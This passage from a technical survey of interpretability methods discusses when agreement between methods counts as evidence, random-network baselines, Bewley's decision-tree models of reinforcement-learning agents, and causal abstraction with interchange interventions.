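Philosophers still disagree about whether robustness can do more than this. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni, in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, extend Wimsatt's argument to models, arguing that different simplifications act as independent routes to a result. Harris replies that scales agree because a person's weight causes their readings, whereas a fact about the world does not cause a model to imply it. McLoone, Orzack and Sober (2025) object that whether a model implies a result is a matter of logic, so a perfect reasoner would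 learn nothing from another derivation. Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, answers that real modellers are not perfect reasoners, and that when they find they can derive a result without an assumption they had thought necessary, they have reason to put more trust in the remaining assumptions. He accepts that this alone adds no empirical evidence for the result. Agreement between experiments does add empirical evidence, because experimental results are observations.

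Most interpretability methods are closer to experiments. Patching activations or fitting a probe involves measuring a real network, so two methods can agree because of what the network computes. This advantage disappears if either method would have given much the same output for any network.

### What shared errors do to the numbers

Suppose an investigator gives a hypothesis $H$ about an agent a probability of 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9. A test is right 80% of the time either way, so it is positive in 80% of cases where $H$ is true and in 20% of cases where $H$ is false. A positive result multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio:

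$$\frac{P(\text{positive} \mid H)}{P(\text{positive} \mid \text{not } H)} = \frac{0.8}{0.2} = 4$$

One positive result makes the odds 4 to 9, a probability of about 0.31. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, show that for a further test to add its full weight, the tests must be independent given the hypothesis. This means that if you already knew whether $H$ is true, learning the result of one test would not help you predict the result of the other. The likelihood ratios then multiply. Two positive results give $4 \times 4 = 16$, so the odds are 16 to 9 and the probability is 0.64. A third would raise it to 0.88.

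The gain depends entirely on how the errors are related. In every row of this table, each test alone is still right 80% of the time:

| How the errors of two tests are related | Both positive if $H$ is true | Both positive if $H$ is false | Probability of $H$ after two positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 64% | 4% | 0.64 |
| The second test copies the first in half of cases | 72% | 12% | 0.40 |
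| Fully shared | 80% | 20% | 0.31 |
| False positives always coincide, misses never do | 60% | 20% | 0.25 |

When the tests share all their errors, further tests add nothing. In the last row, two positive results are weaker evidence than one. Stegenga and Menon prove that such cases are possible even when the tests rely on different materials, assumptions and theories, which many philosophers had treated as sufficient for a robustness argument. The value of agreement depends on whether the tests tend to fail together, and very different methods may still do so.

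Biologists made this mistake with mesosomes, structures they thought they had discovered inside bacteria in the 1950s and 1960s. In 1960 Philip Fitz-James reported seeing them with both electron and light microscopes, in cells preserved in several ways and in living bacteria treated with a special stain. Other researchers purified mesosomes and spent years trying to work out their function. Most scientists eventually concluded, partly from results with newer ways of preserving cells, that mesosomes were artefacts.

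Some shared assumptions are harmless. Stegenga and Menon point out that two microscopes may both rely on the theory of light without weakening the argument, because that theory is almost certainly true. Similarly, two interpretability methods may safely use the same software for computing gradients, but using the same set of test levels is much riskier.

### The coin again

Imagine 1,000 CoinRun agents, of which 100 pursue the coin. Another 180 run to the right-hand end of the level, and the remaining 720 do neither. An investigator has only the original levels, where the coin is always at the right-hand end, and applies three tests to every agent:

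- whether it usually gets the coin;
- whether a decision tree that uses the distance to the coin predicts its moves;
- whether the part of the screen containing the coin has a high attribution score.

Suppose all three tests are positive for any agent that regularly reaches the end of the level, and negative for the others. Of the 100 agents that pursue the coin, 80 are skilful enough to reach it. All 180 agents that run to the right-hand end also pass. The behavioural test selects these 260 agents, of which 80, or 31%, pursue the coin. The decision tree and the attribution scores select the same 260, so the figure is still 31% even when all three methods agree.

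A test on levels where the coin is somewhere else would add information. If it is right 80% of the time for both kinds of agent, it will be positive for 64 of the 80 coin-seekers and 36 of the 180 others. Of the 100 agents that pass both tests, 64 pursue the coin, the same as for two independent tests. If the new test is negative, the probability that an agent pursues the coin returns to its starting value of 10% (16 out of 160). One behavioural test on new levels adds more information here than two additional methods on the old ones.

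Writing about evidence in general, the philosopher Schupbach similarly argues that probabilistic independence is the wrong way to define diverse evidence, and that a new method is valuable if it can rule out a rival explanation of the agreement so far. Here the rival explanation is that the agent only runs to the right, and moving the coin tests it. Schupbach's account is still debated, and *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris, 2025) discusses its limits for scientific models. The account is practical for investigators because it starts from a specific rival explanation. It is hard to estimate how strongly the errors of a probe and a decision tree are correlated, but an investigator can often list the ways both could be wrong.

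### Two criteria for trusting an explanation

In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) turn the robustness argument into conditions that researchers could check. They require each method to be reliable on its own before its agreement with other methods counts as evidence.

Let $A(f)$ be the explanation that method $A$ gives of a system $f$, let $d$ measure how different two explanations are, and let $D$ measure how different two systems are. A method is reliable on its own if it gives similar explanations of similar systems and different explanations of different ones:

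$$D(f, g) < s \;\Rightarrow\; d\big(A(f), A(g)\big) < \delta$$

$$D(f, g) > s' \;\Rightarrow\; d\big(A(f), A(g)\big) > \delta'$$

Investigators choose the thresholds $s$, $s'$, $\delta$ and $\delta'$ to suit the case. Schuster and Boge then ask whether a second method $B$ agrees with $A$. Since the two may produce different kinds of output, the comparison needs a translation $T$ that puts $B$'s explanation into the form of $A$'s:

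$$d\big(A(f), T(B(f))\big) < \varepsilon$$

$$D(f, g) > s'' \;\Rightarrow\; d\big(A(f), T(B(g))\big) > \varepsilon'$$

The last condition rules out blind agreement. If $A$'s explanation of one system matches $B$'s explanation of a completely different system, their agreement on either system means little. All four conditions also have versions for single decisions, which use input-output pairs instead of whole systems. Different decisions can have the same explanation, as when the CoinRun agent jumps over two different obstacles, so Schuster and Boge allow a weaker requirement, that such matches be improbable.

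Existing methods have failed several of these conditions. In one experiment that Schuster and Boge cite, adding a constant to the input data changed several kinds of attribution map but not the network's predictions. In another case, a method produced nearly identical maps for two radically different predictions about an image. This second fault could hide a serious weakness in the network, because the method would give the same explanation for an image and a slightly altered copy even if the network classified them differently.

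The methods being compared must also address the same question. A SHAP summary of a whole model and a LIME explanation of a single prediction do not belong in the same analysis, whether or not they match. When the question is the same, Schuster and Boge expect that a translation usually exists, and mention Shap-CAM, a method that turns Shapley values into heat maps.

Translating two methods' results into common terms can create agreement as well as reveal it. Suppose one method scores each of the 4,096 pixels on the CoinRun screen, and another gives a decision tree that branches on distances to objects. An investigator could add up the pixel scores for each object and compare the resulting ranking with the order in which the tree uses the objects. If the pixel scores highlight the coin and the tree uses the wall, the methods disagree. But if the investigator groups the coin and the wall into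 a single object called "the end of the level", the same results count as agreement.

The choice of $D$ matters just as much. Schuster and Boge suggest comparing systems by their outputs, but add that some cases need a measure that also considers architecture. If $D$ compares only outputs, two networks that compute XOR in different ways count as identical, so a method that correctly explained them differently would fail. The original CoinRun agent and an agent trained with randomly placed coins also act much alike on the original levels, so the conditions require the methods to distinguish them only when $D$ also covers levels where the coin has moved.

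Schuster and Boge present their criteria as necessary but not sufficient for trust. Their paper is conceptual, and they note that the failures they cite do not show how often an explanation that meets the criteria is correct. Measuring this would require networks whose mechanisms are already known.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

The condition that different systems get different explanations is easy to test in an extreme case, by comparing a trained network with one that has random weights. The random network has learned nothing, so a method that explains both in the same way can't be describing what the trained network learned. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues applied this test to saliency maps, which highlight the pixels with the highest attribution scores. Schuster and Boge report that the maps for trained and untrained networks of the same design were strikingly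 similar. A map can look convincing if it follows the outlines of the objects in a picture, whatever the network does with them. Two such maps would also agree with each other, because they follow the same outlines.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar findings about other methods. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotional content. The analysis tested many spots without correcting for the fact that some would match by chance. AI researchers have similarly obtained plausible explanations of random networks from probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery and methods that match networks to causal models.

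The remedy that the paper proposes is a statistical test. The investigator applies a method to the trained network and records a score $T_{\text{obs}}$, such as a probe's accuracy. The next step is to apply the same method to $B$ comparison networks that lack the mechanism in question, for example because their weights are random, and to count how many score at least as high. The p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of comparison networks with } T \geq T_{\text{obs}}}{B + 1}$$

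If the trained network does not differ from the comparison networks in the relevant respect, a p-value of 0.05 or less will occur at most 5% of the time. Twenty comparison networks are enough to reach this level, because the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper applies the test to three probing tasks, each with 100 comparison networks. In one, probes classified film reviews as positive or negative from the activations of BERT, a language model from 2018. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but not significantly better at any layer than probes on copies of BERT with random weights. Even random weights give each word its own pattern of activations, so a probe can still learn which words occur in favourable reviews. The trained model's advantage grew in the later layers, however, so the result does not show that BERT ignores sentiment.

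Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, beat the random copies only in BERT's middle layers. The third task was to read the latitude and longitude of places from the activations for their names in Pythia-160M, a small language model. Here the comparison networks kept the trained word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the model's input, but had random weights everywhere else. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. That figure fell to about 38% after the random layers but rose slightly after the trained layers, and by the end the difference was clearly significant. The trained layers do improve the representation of location, but a comparison with guessing would not have separated this improvement from the information already in the embeddings.

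Investigators could also compare how closely methods agree on a trained agent and on random copies of it. Suppose two attribution methods rank the pixels of a game screen with a correlation of 0.7 for the trained agent and about 0.65 for the random copies. Most of the agreement then comes from the methods and the images, and only the small difference could reflect what the agent learned.

### Choosing the right comparison

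*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that beating a random network is a low bar. The test can show that a result depends on training, but it does not solve the problem of identifiability. When several explanations fit the evidence equally well, the paper recommends that researchers report all of them. It also suggests comparisons with other networks, including partly trained ones and ones with only some random layers, which answer different questions.

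In the coin example, the choice of comparison agents would determine the result. Suppose an investigator applies the three tests to the original agent on the original levels, and all three indicate that it pursues the coin. If the comparison is 20 agents with random weights, probably none of them will regularly reach the end of a level, so none will pass. The p-value is then 1/21, and the false explanation looks significant. If the comparison is instead 20 agents trained on the same levels with a reward for touching the end wall and none for the coin, all of them pass, and the p-value is 21/21, or 1. The tests cannot distinguish an agent that pursues the coin from one that pursues the wall, even when all three agree.

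Training 20 more agents is feasible for a small game but not for a large language model. Some comparisons take much less compute because they don't require training the model again, such as shuffling the labels before training a probe or randomising a few layers of an existing model. But these would not replace the wall-seeking agents, because they remove what the model has learned without putting the rival explanation in its place. For a language-model agent, changing the environment so that the rival explanations predict different actions will often be more practical than building a network for each rival.

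## Can decision trees serve as a common language for describing an agent?

Schuster and Boge's test of agreement requires translating one method's results into the terms of another. When there are many methods, it is simpler to express every finding in a shared representation language. Albrecht and Stone similarly called for one representation that supports many ways of modelling an agent in their 2017 survey of how autonomous agents model one another.

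A common language for describing an agent must cover the main things people want to know about it: what it does, what it is trying to achieve, how its situation changes as it acts, and how training altered its behaviour. It must also divide situations in the same way for each of these, or "the agent brakes here" and "the agent expects little reward here" may refer to different situations. It needs to keep any distinction that findings could disagree about, such as the one between the coin and the end wall in CoinRun. People must also be able to read the resulting description and check it against the agent.

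Decision trees are one candidate for a common language. Reinforcement learning researchers have long used them for separate purposes, and *Iterative Bounding MDPs* lists trees that represent policies, value functions, rewards, the effects of actions and the probabilities of moving between states. Tom Bewley of the University of Bristol tried to represent all of these within one framework. His doctoral thesis, *Tree Models for Interpretable Agents* (2024), brings together several years of work on the idea.

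### How a tree divides up situations

Suppose a list of numerical features, such as position and speed, describes each state. A decision tree starts by comparing one feature with a threshold. The result leads to another comparison, and so on until the state reaches a leaf, where the tree stores its predictions. Every state belongs to exactly one leaf. With two features, each leaf covers a rectangle in the space of possible states, and with more features it covers a higher-dimensional box.

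Most trees that explain agents predict only the next action. *TripleTree* (Bewley and Lawry, 2020) stores three predictions at each leaf: the action, the value (the discounted reward still to come), and the change in the state from one step to the next. It also records how often the agent moves from each leaf to every other. It builds all of this from an ordered record of states, actions and rewards, without access to the agent's network.

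To grow the tree, the algorithm tries every feature and threshold and looks for the split that makes the resulting groups most uniform. It measures the lack of uniformity, or impurity, of actions by

$$I = \sum_a p_a(1-p_a)$$

where $p_a$ is the share of the group's states in which the agent takes action $a$. For values and changes of state, the impurity is the variance, with a scaling factor that stops features with large numbers from dominating. If a split divides $n$ states into groups of $n_0$ and $n_1$, its quality is the reduction in impurity:

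$$Q = I - \frac{n_0 I_0 + n_1 I_1}{n}$$

The algorithm calculates this quality for actions ($A$), values ($V$) and changes of state ($D$), divides each by the impurity of the whole dataset to put them on the same scale, and adds them up:

$$Q^* = \theta_A \frac{Q_A}{I_A^{\text{all}}} + \theta_V \frac{Q_V}{I_V^{\text{all}}} + \theta_D \frac{Q_D}{I_D^{\text{all}}}$$

The investigator chooses the weights $\theta$. Setting $\theta_A = 1$ and the others to 0 gives an ordinary surrogate model of the policy.

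### A split worked by hand

Imagine a game like CoinRun in which the player also has an energy level. The player always moves right, faster when it has more energy, and the agent decides only whether to jump. Energy falls by the same amount at every step, so only the change in distance to the next obstacle varies from step to step.

| State | Distance to obstacle | Energy | Action | Value | Change in distance |
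|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 20 | Jump | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | 6 | 20 | Run | 4 | −1 |
| 3 | 2 | 40 | Jump | 2 | −1 |
| 4 | 6 | 40 | Run | 4 | −1 |
| 5 | 2 | 60 | Jump | 6 | −2 |
| 6 | 6 | 60 | Run | 8 | −2 |
| 7 | 2 | 80 | Jump | 6 | −2 |
| 8 | 6 | 80 | Run | 8 | −2 |

For the action alone, the impurity is $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.5$, because half of the actions are jumps and half are runs. Splitting at a distance of 4 puts all the jumps in one group and all the runs in the other. Both groups then have an impurity of 0, so $Q_A = 0.5$, the largest possible reduction. Splitting by energy at any threshold leaves equal numbers of jumps and runs in each group, so it does not reduce the impurity. The finished tree has one rule, "jump if the obstacle is closer than 4", and does not use energy.

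The values have a mean of 5 and a variance of 5. Splitting at an energy of 50 gives the groups 2, 4, 2, 4 and 6, 8, 6, 8. Each has a variance of 1, so $Q_V = 5 - 1 = 4$, or 80% of the original variance. Splitting by distance gives 2, 2, 6, 6 and 4, 4, 8, 8, each with a variance of 4, so it removes only 20%. The energy split also removes all the variation in how far the player moves, and the distance split removes none. The table shows these reductions as shares of the original impurity, with equal weights of one third in the last column:

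| Split | Action | Value | Change | $Q^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance below 4 | 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Energy below 30 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Energy below 50 | 0 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Energy below 70 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

TripleTree would therefore split by energy first and then split both groups by distance. The resulting four leaves describe all eight states exactly. But if the tree could have only two leaves, the choice of weights would determine whether the reader learned about obstacles or energy.

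### Reading actions, value and movement together

Bewley and Lawry first tested the method on a simulated car on a straight road with a wall at each end. They used four versions with different rewards for speed and for hitting each wall, and recorded 10,000 steps of the best policy for each. As the trees grew towards 200 leaves, those with equal weights predicted actions and changes of state almost as well as trees grown to predict only one of these. They were noticeably worse at predicting value, so for this task Bewley and Lawry recommend a weight of 0.6 for value and 0.2 each for actions and changes of state.

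A harder test used a trained agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. Eight numbers describe the craft's position, speed, rotation and contact with the ground. Bewley and Lawry grew a tree from 100,000 observations and chose the version with 450 leaves based on its errors on separate data. The errors did not fall close to zero, especially for changes of state, but the tree still revealed a flaw in the agent, which obtained less value when it approached from the right even though the task is the same from both sides. Paths reconstructed from the leaf-to-leaf movements suggested that this was because approaches from the right were wider and occasionally missed the landing zone, after which the craft had to shuffle along the ground.

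Here, Bewley and Lawry could use a finding about movement to explain a finding about value, because both referred to the same regions. But the explanation rests on their reading of the plots, and they did not test it by altering the agent's approach. All the predictions also came from one set of observations, so the agreement among them is not independent evidence.

### Comparing stages of learning

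A tree can also show what changed during training if the algorithm chooses splits for that purpose. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2022), in *Summarising and Comparing Agent Dynamics with Contrastive Spatiotemporal Abstraction*, divide both the state space and the training history. Let $J_i$ be the probabilities of all the possible moves between regions during period $i$, and let $\rho_i$ be the weight given to that period. The algorithm looks for regions and periods with a large Jensen–Shannon divergence,

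$$\text{JSD} = H\Big(\sum_i \rho_i J_i\Big) - \sum_i \rho_i H(J_i)$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. This quantity measures how much one observed move reveals about the period it came from. For two equally weighted periods, it is 0 if the agent made the same moves equally often in both, and 1 bit if the two periods had no moves in common. Adding regions or periods tends to increase the divergence, so the algorithm subtracts a fixed penalty for each one and stops when further splits are not worth the cost.

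The researchers applied this to 750 episodes of an agent learning to cross a maze, and obtained 12 regions and 10 periods. The first and third splits fell exactly on the two inner walls, although the algorithm was given only a record of the agent's movements. Learning to get past these walls was a major change in the agent's behaviour. The summary also showed a temporary setback in the sixth period, when the agent often got stuck below the upper wall.

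In a second experiment, the spacecraft acted at random for 250 episodes and then learnt for another 250. The algorithm found six periods, and all five boundaries between them fell in the learning half, as they should. Eight of the 11 splits of the state space were based on horizontal position or speed. The researchers attribute this to gravity, which largely determines vertical movement throughout training. They judged the summaries by inspection and did not test whether the summaries helped other people understand the agent.

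The method can compare separate agents as well as stages of training. An investigator could apply it to the original CoinRun agent and one trained with randomly placed coins, using levels where the coin has moved. The regions should then show where the two agents' paths diverge, if the state description includes the coin's position. But contrastive regions leave out whatever the agents have in common, so a flaw present in every period of training would not produce a split.

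### Goals as trees

Trees can represent goals too, by assigning a reward to each leaf. Bewley and Lecue (2021), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, learn such a tree from people's preferences. A person watches pairs of recorded runs and says which is better. The algorithm gives each run $i$ a score $g_i$ that fits these answers, and spreads the score evenly over the run's $T_i$ steps. If $n_{il}$ of those steps fall in leaf $l$, the leaf's reward is

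$$r_l = \frac{\sum_i n_{il}\, g_i / T_i}{\sum_i n_{il}}$$

For example, if two 20-step runs score 10 and 2, each step is worth 0.5 in the first run and 0.1 in the second. A leaf that contains three steps from the first run and one from the second has a reward of $(3 \times 0.5 + 0.1)/4 = 0.4$. The algorithm adds splits to fit the scores, then removes those that do too little to help predict the preferences. An agent can then train on the tree's rewards.

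Bewley and Lecue tried this on four simulated tasks, using 600 to 620 preferences for each, about an hour's work for a person. In one experiment, a program generated the preferences from each task's original reward function. Agents trained on the trees did as well as an agent trained on the original reward at balancing a pendulum and driving a robot car, and slightly worse at landing a spacecraft and crossing a maze. In another experiment, 62 people supplied the preferences. The agents still did well with the pendulum and the spacecraft, but failed with the maze and the car.

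The car's tree showed the mistake: it penalised leaving a narrow corridor straight ahead of the starting point, even when the goal was elsewhere. The car always started facing right and drove straight ahead in most of the successful recorded runs, so the algorithm attributed their success to staying in the corridor. The CoinRun agent confused the coin with the end wall in the same way. With a reward tree, researchers can at least read the branches to find the faulty one.

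*Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) compared trees with neural networks as reward models on three simulated flying tasks. Each model learnt from 1,000 preferences generated by a program, not by pilots. The table shows the median loss in performance over 10 repeats, on a scale where an agent trained on the true reward would score 0 and one that acted at random would score 1.

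| Task | Neural network reward | Tree reward |
|---|---|---|
| Follow another aircraft in a straight line | 0.000 | 0.120 |
| Chase an aircraft that turns at random | −0.030 | 0.040 |
| Approach a runway | 0.014 | 0.050 |

Negative scores mean the agent did better with the learnt reward than with the true one. The networks did slightly better in every task, but the trees had only about 20 leaves and people could read them.

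The best tree for the chase had 17 leaves. It had learnt the altitude threshold of 50, below which the true reward included a large penalty. The true reward also favoured a distance of 20 from the other aircraft, but the lowest distance in any of the tree's rules was 43.3. The tree used some features that played no part in the true reward. It also gave one leaf a high reward because of a single step from a good run, at a distance where the reward should have been low. The agent still slightly outperformed one with access to the true reward, so good performance did not show that the tree had recovered the goal correctly.

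A reward tree describes the objective that people gave an agent. The agent may learn a different goal, as happened in CoinRun. The aircraft agents are a special case because the tree is part of how they make decisions. They choose each action by predicting the results of several action sequences and picking the sequence with the highest reward under the tree. If the policy is a separate network trained on the tree's rewards, investigators still have to find out what that network learnt.

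### Copying the agent or performing the task well

A decision tree that predicts an agent's actions can also control the vehicle or game character in the agent's place. In *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, Bewley (2020) argues that matching the agent and performing well are different aims, and that judging the tree by its performance confuses them. He builds on a 2004 paper by Zhou about extracting rules from neural networks. When a network gives a wrong answer, the rules must either reproduce the mistake, which improves fidelity to the network, or correct it, which improves performance.

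For agents, the conflict is worse because small differences accumulate. Let $\pi_T$ be the tree's policy, $\pi$ the agent's, and $d$ the distribution of states used for the comparison. The tree's fidelity is then

$$F = P_{s \sim d}\big(\pi_T(s) = \pi(s)\big)$$

Investigators usually take $d$ from the agent's own runs. But if the tree is in control and makes one choice that the agent would not have made, it may reach states that the agent never visited, and the data contain no examples of what the agent would do there. If a tree matches the agent in 99.9% of states and its errors are independent, the probability that it matches the agent for 1,000 steps in a row is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%.

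In one of Bewley's driving studies, the largest trees matched the original policies in over 99.9% of the test states, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. In a 2019 study by Coppens and colleagues, a tree trained to copy an agent playing a Mario game obtained about 30% less reward than the agent. Increasing the tree's depth from 6 to 7, which doubled its size, brought no improvement.

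Bewley concludes that researchers should choose one aim. Those who want a readable agent should optimise performance and may discard the network once the tree is good enough. Those who want to understand the network should optimise fidelity, and a tree that outperforms the agent is a bad result because it hides the agent's weaknesses. For example, a tree that collected the coin on altered CoinRun levels would outperform the original agent but describe it inaccurately.

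Running the tree in the environment can still be a useful check, although Bewley advises against scoring fidelity this way. If the tree crashes where the agent does not, they must differ in a way that affects the outcome, and an investigator can look for the first action that differs. Equal scores are much weaker evidence that the two match, because two policies can earn the same reward in very different ways.

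Fidelity also depends on the tree's size. A small tree has to merge situations that the agent treats differently, as a two-leaf tree would in the energy example. Each split tests only one feature, so a rule that compares two, such as "brake if speed exceeds distance", has to be approximated by a staircase of many small splits. The spacecraft tree has 450 leaves, more than anyone can easily read, so Bewley and Lawry plotted two features at a time and averaged over the other six. These plots are readable, but averaging can hide an effect that depends on a third feature.

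### How much of the toolkit exists?

Bewley built and tested trees for policies, values, changes of state, stages of learning and rewards, along with ways to turn them into text and diagrams. For instance, TripleTree can produce the explanation that a car would have braked if its speed had been above a certain threshold. Bewley writes in the thesis abstract that these methods offer insights that "could be combined in a unified interpretability toolkit". The published experiments test the parts separately, and combining them is a possible next step.

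Bewley and his co-authors tested TripleTree, the contrastive method and reward trees on the spacecraft task, but each time with a different agent and a newly grown tree. The three sets of results therefore have the same form but divide the space into different regions. One could overlay the regions, but a tree with 12 leaves and another with 20 may together divide the space into as many as 240 pieces. Growing one tree for every purpose would avoid this, but would require more compromises like those made in choosing TripleTree's weights.

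The thesis also leaves to future work thorough user studies in real-world settings, more scalable algorithms, and systems of several interacting agents. Without user studies, it is unclear how much the trees help anyone other than their designers. The 62 participants in the preference experiment compared runs but did not have to use a tree to understand an agent.

### Agents that see images or read text

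TripleTree requires every feature of the state to have a clear meaning. The road and the maze have two such features, the spacecraft eight and the aircraft 30. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2023) reports that engineers helped choose the aircraft features, which included everything the true rewards depended on. Someone investigating an unfamiliar agent can't be sure that the chosen features include everything its rewards depend on. *Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2020) describes a method that learns both a tree for an agent's policy and which state features the agent uses, so it relies less on a person's choice of features.

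Bewley's results therefore provide little evidence about agents that take in images. For the CoinRun agent, a tree that branched on the brightness of single pixels would be unreadable. Some trees combine many inputs in each test, but Bewley and colleagues avoid these because such tests are much harder to interpret when there are many features. An investigator could instead write software to extract the positions of the coin, the end wall and the obstacles, and grow a tree from those. The tree would describe the agent only in terms of the features the investigator chose. If they left out the end wall, the tree could not reveal that the agent runs towards it.

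A tree could also split on features from inside the network, such as the planned directions that probes decode in the Sokoban agent. This would connect internal findings with behaviour. But a split on a probe's output shows only that the output predicts the agent's action, not that the network uses the decoded information.

For a language-model agent, the state is a long text with no natural list of features. Researchers could define features for a particular question. For the web agent that named missing buttons, these might include whether the page has a search box and whether the agent has used the same selector before. A small tree could then show when the errors occur, and the researchers could check it by editing pages. The tree would not describe the computation that produces the errors. Causal models or natural language may be more suitable for that.

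## Can causal models or natural language connect findings about neural networks?

A tree that predicts an agent's actions leaves out everything between the observation and the action. Probes, patching and circuit studies examine that part, but they produce different kinds of findings. Some concern the concepts a network represents, some the steps it carries out, and others the layers involved. The neuroscientist David Marr proposed a way to sort such findings about the brain, and in 2024 several researchers applied it to neural networks.

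### The task, the algorithm and the implementation

Marr distinguished three levels of explanation. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates them with a cash register. At the computational level, which describes the task, the register adds numbers. At the algorithmic level, it represents the numbers in some form, such as decimal or binary, and follows a procedure, such as adding the last digits first and carrying. At the implementation level, it consists of gears or electronic circuits. Different algorithms can perform the same task, and different machines can run the same algorithm.

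He and colleagues want every interpretability study to state the level of its main claim. In a study of deception by a language model, a researcher working on the task would ask what counts as lying and when the model lies. One working on the algorithm would ask how the model represents the truth and the intention to deceive, and how it combines them. One working on the implementation would ask which layers or attention heads are involved. They judged that most research had dealt with implementation and very little with the task.

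Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, divide the middle level into two kinds of interpretation. "Semantic interpretation" means finding which concepts a network represents, for example with probes. "Algorithmic interpretation" means finding what the network does with those concepts, for example through circuit discovery. They add that without interpretation, a middle-level description of a trained network is trivial, because it can only give the activations as the representation and the whole calculation as the algorithm.

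The Sokoban findings fit this scheme well. The task is to get boxes onto targets. The algorithm extends paths until it selects the strongest one, and the path channels and their connecting weights implement it.

He and colleagues expect the levels to constrain one another, so an inconsistency between them is a reason to investigate further. But the scheme includes no test for inconsistency. Suppose one researcher concludes that a network adds three numbers by first adding two of them, and another reports that eight neurons in the second layer affect the answer. We can assign the first finding to the algorithm level and the second to the implementation level, and still not know whether those eight neurons hold the partial sum.

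### Swapping a partial sum

The theory of causal abstraction provides such a test. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) treats both the network and the proposed algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule for calculating its value from the others. In the low-level model $\mathcal{L}$, the variables are the network's neurons. The high-level model $\mathcal{H}$ has only a few variables, each with a meaning a person can state.

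An alignment connects the two. It assigns a separate group of neurons to each high-level variable and translates the activations of that group into a value of the variable. Neurons outside these groups drop out of the description. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if matching interventions have matching effects:

$$\tau(\mathcal{L}_{i}) = \mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}$$

On the left, the investigator applies an intervention $i$ to the network and uses $\tau$ to translate the resulting state into high-level variables. On the right, the investigator uses $\omega$ to translate the intervention, then applies the translated intervention to the algorithm. The two results must be the same.

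*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) uses a network that adds three whole numbers. The hypothesis is that it computes a partial sum first:

$$S = a + b, \qquad y = S + c$$

A base input of (1, 2, 3) gives $S = 3$ and $y = 6$, and a source input of (4, 5, 6) gives $S = 9$ and $y = 15$. If the algorithm runs on the base input with $S$ set to its source value, it outputs $9 + 3 = 12$. In an interchange intervention, the investigator makes the matching change in the network by running it on the source input, recording the activations of the neurons assigned to $S$, and copying them into a run on the base input. If those neurons hold $a + b$ and the rest of the network uses them as proposed, the network will also output 12, although neither input adds up to 12.

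One correct answer is weak evidence, and this pair of inputs happens to be a poor test. Every number in the source is 3 higher than its counterpart in the base, so swapping the sum of any two numbers gives 12. Changing the source to (4, 6, 9) separates the possibilities:

| What the copied activations hold | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 12 | 13 |
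| $b + c$ | 12 | 16 |
| $a + c$ | 12 | 15 |
| The total | 15 | 19 |
| Only $a$ | 9 | 9 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |

Investigators therefore test many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. For $N$ pairs of a base $b_n$ and a source $s_n$,

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\, y_{\mathcal{L}}(b_n, s_n) = y_{\mathcal{H}}(b_n, s_n) \,\big]$$

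where the term in the sum is 1 if the outputs after the swap match and 0 if they don't. If every source is the same as its base, the swaps change nothing and the formula measures only whether the network and the algorithm behave alike. A surrogate model has to pass only this special case.

In a small enough network, researchers can check every swap. Geiger and colleagues set by hand the weights of a network that decides whether two pairs of shapes have the same relation, meaning that the shapes match in both pairs or differ in both. Two triangle–square pairs, for example, have the same relation because the shapes differ in both. Three shapes in four positions make 81 inputs. Swapping both of the algorithm's intermediate variables, taking each value from its own source input, gives $81^3$ or 531,441 cases, and the network matches the algorithm in all of them.

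A trained network usually spreads a concept over many neurons that also take part in other concepts, so no separate group of neurons corresponds to a variable in the algorithm. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) addresses this by learning a rotation of the activations. The investigator swaps some of the rotated coordinates, reverses the rotation, and runs the rest of the network. Training adjusts the rotation so that the network's outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible.

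A causal model matches a large network only approximately, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out. A single model may also fit some inputs or layers but not others. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) also studies the addition of three numbers, but in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. It considers five causal models, one for each state a layer might be in: no numbers added, one of the three possible pairs added, or all three added. Since each model may be only partly faithful, the paper proposes combining them.

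### Putting other methods into the same terms

Geiger and colleagues show that many existing methods are special cases of causal abstraction. The translation makes it easier to see what each method leaves out:

| Method | Its form as a causal model | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | An interchange intervention under another name | A hypothesis about which variable the copied activations hold |
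| Removing a component | An on–off variable for whether the component is intact | How the network uses the information it has lost |
| Linear probe | New coordinates for the activations, some of which stand for the concept | Evidence that swapping those coordinates changes the output as predicted |
| Sparse autoencoder | A translation of activations into features and back | An exact translation, and a link from features to variables |
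| Steering | A variable that the investigator sets by adding a vector | Evidence that the network sets this variable itself |
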